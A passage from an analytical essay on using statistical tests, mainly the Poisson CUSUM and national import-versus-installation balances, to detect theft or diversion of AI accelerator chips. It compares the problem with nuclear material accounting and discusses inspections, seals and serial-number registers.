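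Learning the normal failure rate from the site's own past fails if the theft is already under way. An inspector who watches for a year while the thief adds 15 false failures a month will take 75 as normal and set k at about 84. The thief can then keep taking 180 chips a year, and the test will signal no more often than it would at an honest site. A test for unusually low counts would detect the drop if the thief stopped. The same problem arises when an inspector learns a plutonium plant's calibration error during a theft, but it is easier to remedy for accelerators, because the manufacturer sees failures of the same model at many sites.

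Even a year of honest reports gives only a rough estimate of the monthly average. If the true average is 60, the mean of twelve months has a standard error of 2.2. If the inspector estimates 57.8, false alarms come about every six years instead of every 20. If the estimate is 62.2, they come less than once in 80 years, but the test takes four months instead of three to raise an alarm for 15 false failures.

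Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for disease surveillance in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*. When they used the estimate directly in the test, false alarms were more frequent than planned in 40–60% of simulated cases, whatever the length of the baseline. They cite an earlier recommendation of at least 200 baseline periods, which would take almost 17 years of monthly reports. They instead set the threshold as if the normal rate were at the upper end of its confidence interval. In the example, the upper end is 63.8 failures a month, which raises the threshold from 17.5 to about 34. The alarm for 15 false failures then takes about five months.

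When applied to chikungunya infections in travelers, the adjusted test found nine outbreaks with one false alarm, while the unadjusted test found 14 outbreaks with 12 false alarms. Which test is better for accelerator counts depends on how much it costs to investigate an alarm.

Inspectors who can examine the failed units don't have to wait for a sequential test. If they pick 10 of the month's 75 reported failures and ask to see the broken chips, they have a 91% chance of asking for at least one of the 15 that the thief has sold. A sequential test on failure reports is therefore most useful where nobody keeps the broken chips, or for deciding which sites to visit.

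### A national balance built from estimates

For a whole country, analysts may have no list at all. Suppose that every month for 24 months, they estimate that 100,000 accelerators enter the country and compare this with an estimate of how many its data centers install. Each month's difference has a random error of 1% of the flow, or 1,000 units, and a systematic error of 1%, for example because the analysts assume too high a price when they convert import values into chip counts. Nobody corrects the price during the two years, so the systematic error is the same every month.

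The variance of the 24-month sum is

24 × 1,000² + 24² × 1,000² = 600 million

and the standard deviation is about 24,500 units. A leak of 500 a month adds up to 12,000. With a false alarm probability of 5%, the whole-period test detects it with a probability of Φ(12,000/24,500 − 1.645), or 12%. Without the systematic error, the standard deviation would be 4,900 units and the detection probability 79%.

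| Systematic error | Chance of detecting 500 a month over 24 months |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 24% |
| 0.2% | 54% |
| None | 79% |

One percent is optimistic, since Epoch AI's correction for double-counted Oracle chips alone changed its world total by 5%. With a 5% error, the test is almost worthless. Even with 1%, a leak has to reach about 3,400 units a month, or 3.4% of the flow, before the test detects it with 95% probability. As with plutonium, a longer record would hardly lower that threshold.

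If a leak begins after 12 clean months, the best test for an analyst who knows the starting month would detect a leak of 500 a month with 35% probability and one of 2,000 a month almost certainly. The whole-period test would detect the larger leak only 25% of the time. Page's test on the transformed differences would do worse than the best test because the analyst has to search for the starting month, but it is a better choice than the whole-period test for this kind of leak.

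To reduce the systematic error, analysts would have to replace estimates with counts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a chain of custody, in which firms document every transfer and storage of components, and inspections of chip factories that include inventory audits. Exact production and sales figures would remove the error from converting revenue into chips. Analysts could also count every chip in a few data centers and use the results to correct their estimate for the rest.

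The sales channel will probably remain a weak point. According to IAPS, a few large distributors sell chips to small resellers scattered around the world, and following the paperwork for every chip isn't feasible. IAPS therefore considers document checks practical mainly for direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries.

### How far the comparison with plutonium holds

A plutonium plant can learn the size of its measurement errors by measuring known standards. Estimates of chip counts can't be checked this way until someone makes a full count. If the chips have serial numbers, the measurement error is zero in principle, but records can lag behind events. If it takes a month to record a failed chip, a 10,000-unit site with a replacement rate of 0.45% a year has about four units missing for innocent reasons at any time. A monthly sample of 200 would include at least one of them about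 8% of the time. At a replacement rate of 9% a year, the sample would include at least one in 78% of months, and inspectors would soon stop treating a missing unit as a finding, so the test depends on prompt failure reports.

The Poisson CUSUM in the example assumes that monthly counts are independent. Inspectors can make their own sampling results independent by drawing a new random sample each month, but the failures themselves may not be independent. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of cluster reliability, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones that recur in the same servers. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines. Counting permanent removals avoids much of this repetition because a chip can be scrapped only once, but chips from a bad production batch can still fail together. If clustering doubled the variance of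 the monthly count, the CUSUM would give a false alarm roughly every three years instead of every 20.

**Product generations.** A reprocessing plant may run the same process for decades, while a data center replaces its chips every few years. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions when operators train models on newly introduced accelerators. Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100 as on the older A100, although other parts of the H100 had become more reliable. A new chip model can therefore raise the number of failures without any theft, and so can expanding the site. If a site grows from 160,000 to 200,000 chips, its normal failures rise from 60 to 75 a month, the same increase that the leak would cause.

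Rogerson and Yamada show how to adjust the Poisson CUSUM when expected counts vary over time. Each period gets its own expected count and reference value k, and the inspector rescales the result so that one threshold works for the whole record. They warn that when the expected counts are wrong, alarms reflect errors in the model more than changes in the disease. In their data from Boston clinics, daily cases of respiratory infection rose by about 10% overall, and the test raised alarms in 58 of 287 districts.

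In the national balance, a new generation also brings a new price and a new conversion error. If the errors for the two generations are independent, the monthly difference jumps by about 1,400 units in a typical case, nearly three times the leak. A test that looks for a change would probably flag this jump as the start or end of a leak. Two independent errors partly cancel over the two years, which would raise the whole-period test's detection probability, but only from 12% to 17%.

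FindLaw's *Nuclear material control and accounting for special nuclear material* reproduces the US rules for nuclear material of moderate strategic significance. The rules require checks that can detect records falsified by any one employee or by two people working together. These checks protect an honest company against dishonest staff, but with chips the company itself may be the suspect, so inspectors need evidence that it doesn't control. Nuclear inspectors get this by repeating some of the operator's measurements. Chip inspectors would have to choose which serial numbers to check and keep the choice secret until they arrive.

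A site can pass inspection of even a well-chosen sample if it replaces missing servers with replicas. According to IAPS's summary of the Supermicro indictment, the defendants allegedly replaced servers they had already shipped to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. If the thief in the first case left such replicas and inspectors recognized only one in ten, their chance of finding at least one by the fourth month would fall from 87% to 18%.

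IAPS recommends that inspectors look for signs of tampering and check that the equipment works. For stronger evidence, they can power on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key. This takes longer than reading a label, but a small, properly tested sample gives better evidence than a large one checked only by eye. In the example, 20 fully tested units a month would do as well as 200 quick checks.

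Nuclear inspectors also put seals on containers so that they don't have to measure the contents again. Scher and colleagues cite the more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities as a precedent for continuous monitoring of chips. A seal on a tested rack would make later visits faster, but staff would have to break it for every repair.

After an alarm at a plutonium plant, staff may have to search the whole balance area for a leak or a faulty gauge. With accelerators, a missing serial number identifies a particular chip and its last known owner. An alarm from failure reports points to one site, where inspectors can ask for the broken units. An alarm from the national balance gives no lead, so an agency would have to start with whichever importers looked suspicious for other reasons.

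### The case for and against using them

The best argument for a sequential test on failure reports is that it costs little. Operators already record failures for repairs and warranty claims, and a spreadsheet can do the calculation. In the example, a thief who wants to avoid an alarm for several years can take only about two chips a month. IAPS argues that a check can be worthwhile even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more costly.

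A threshold fixed in advance also makes a discrepancy harder to explain away. Staff at Thorp dismissed a small deviation for months. The 2014 edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations makes such dismissals harder by requiring certain nuclear plants to look for measurement bias and unidentified losses, and to investigate any cumulative inventory difference above three formula kilograms. An export agency could adopt a similar rule for unexplained chip shortages without deciding which statistical test is best.

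The main argument against the tests is that they are weakest where records are poor, which is where they seem most needed. After two years without an alarm in the national balance, an analyst could rule out a steady leak of 3,400 chips a month with some confidence, but not one of 500. Officials might still take the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing was missing. Where records are good, checking individual chips is faster and also shows which ones are gone. A test at the data center would also miss chips diverted before installation, which is how most of the known diversions happened.

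Staff time is limited too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible today but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. An agency that had to choose would do better to spend its money on a register of serial numbers and random checks against it. The same register would supply the failure reports for a Poisson CUSUM at little extra cost, and the agency could use the CUSUM's alarms to decide where to send inspectors next. A test on national estimates would be useful mainly for finding very large discrepancies, at least until the systematic error is well below 1%.
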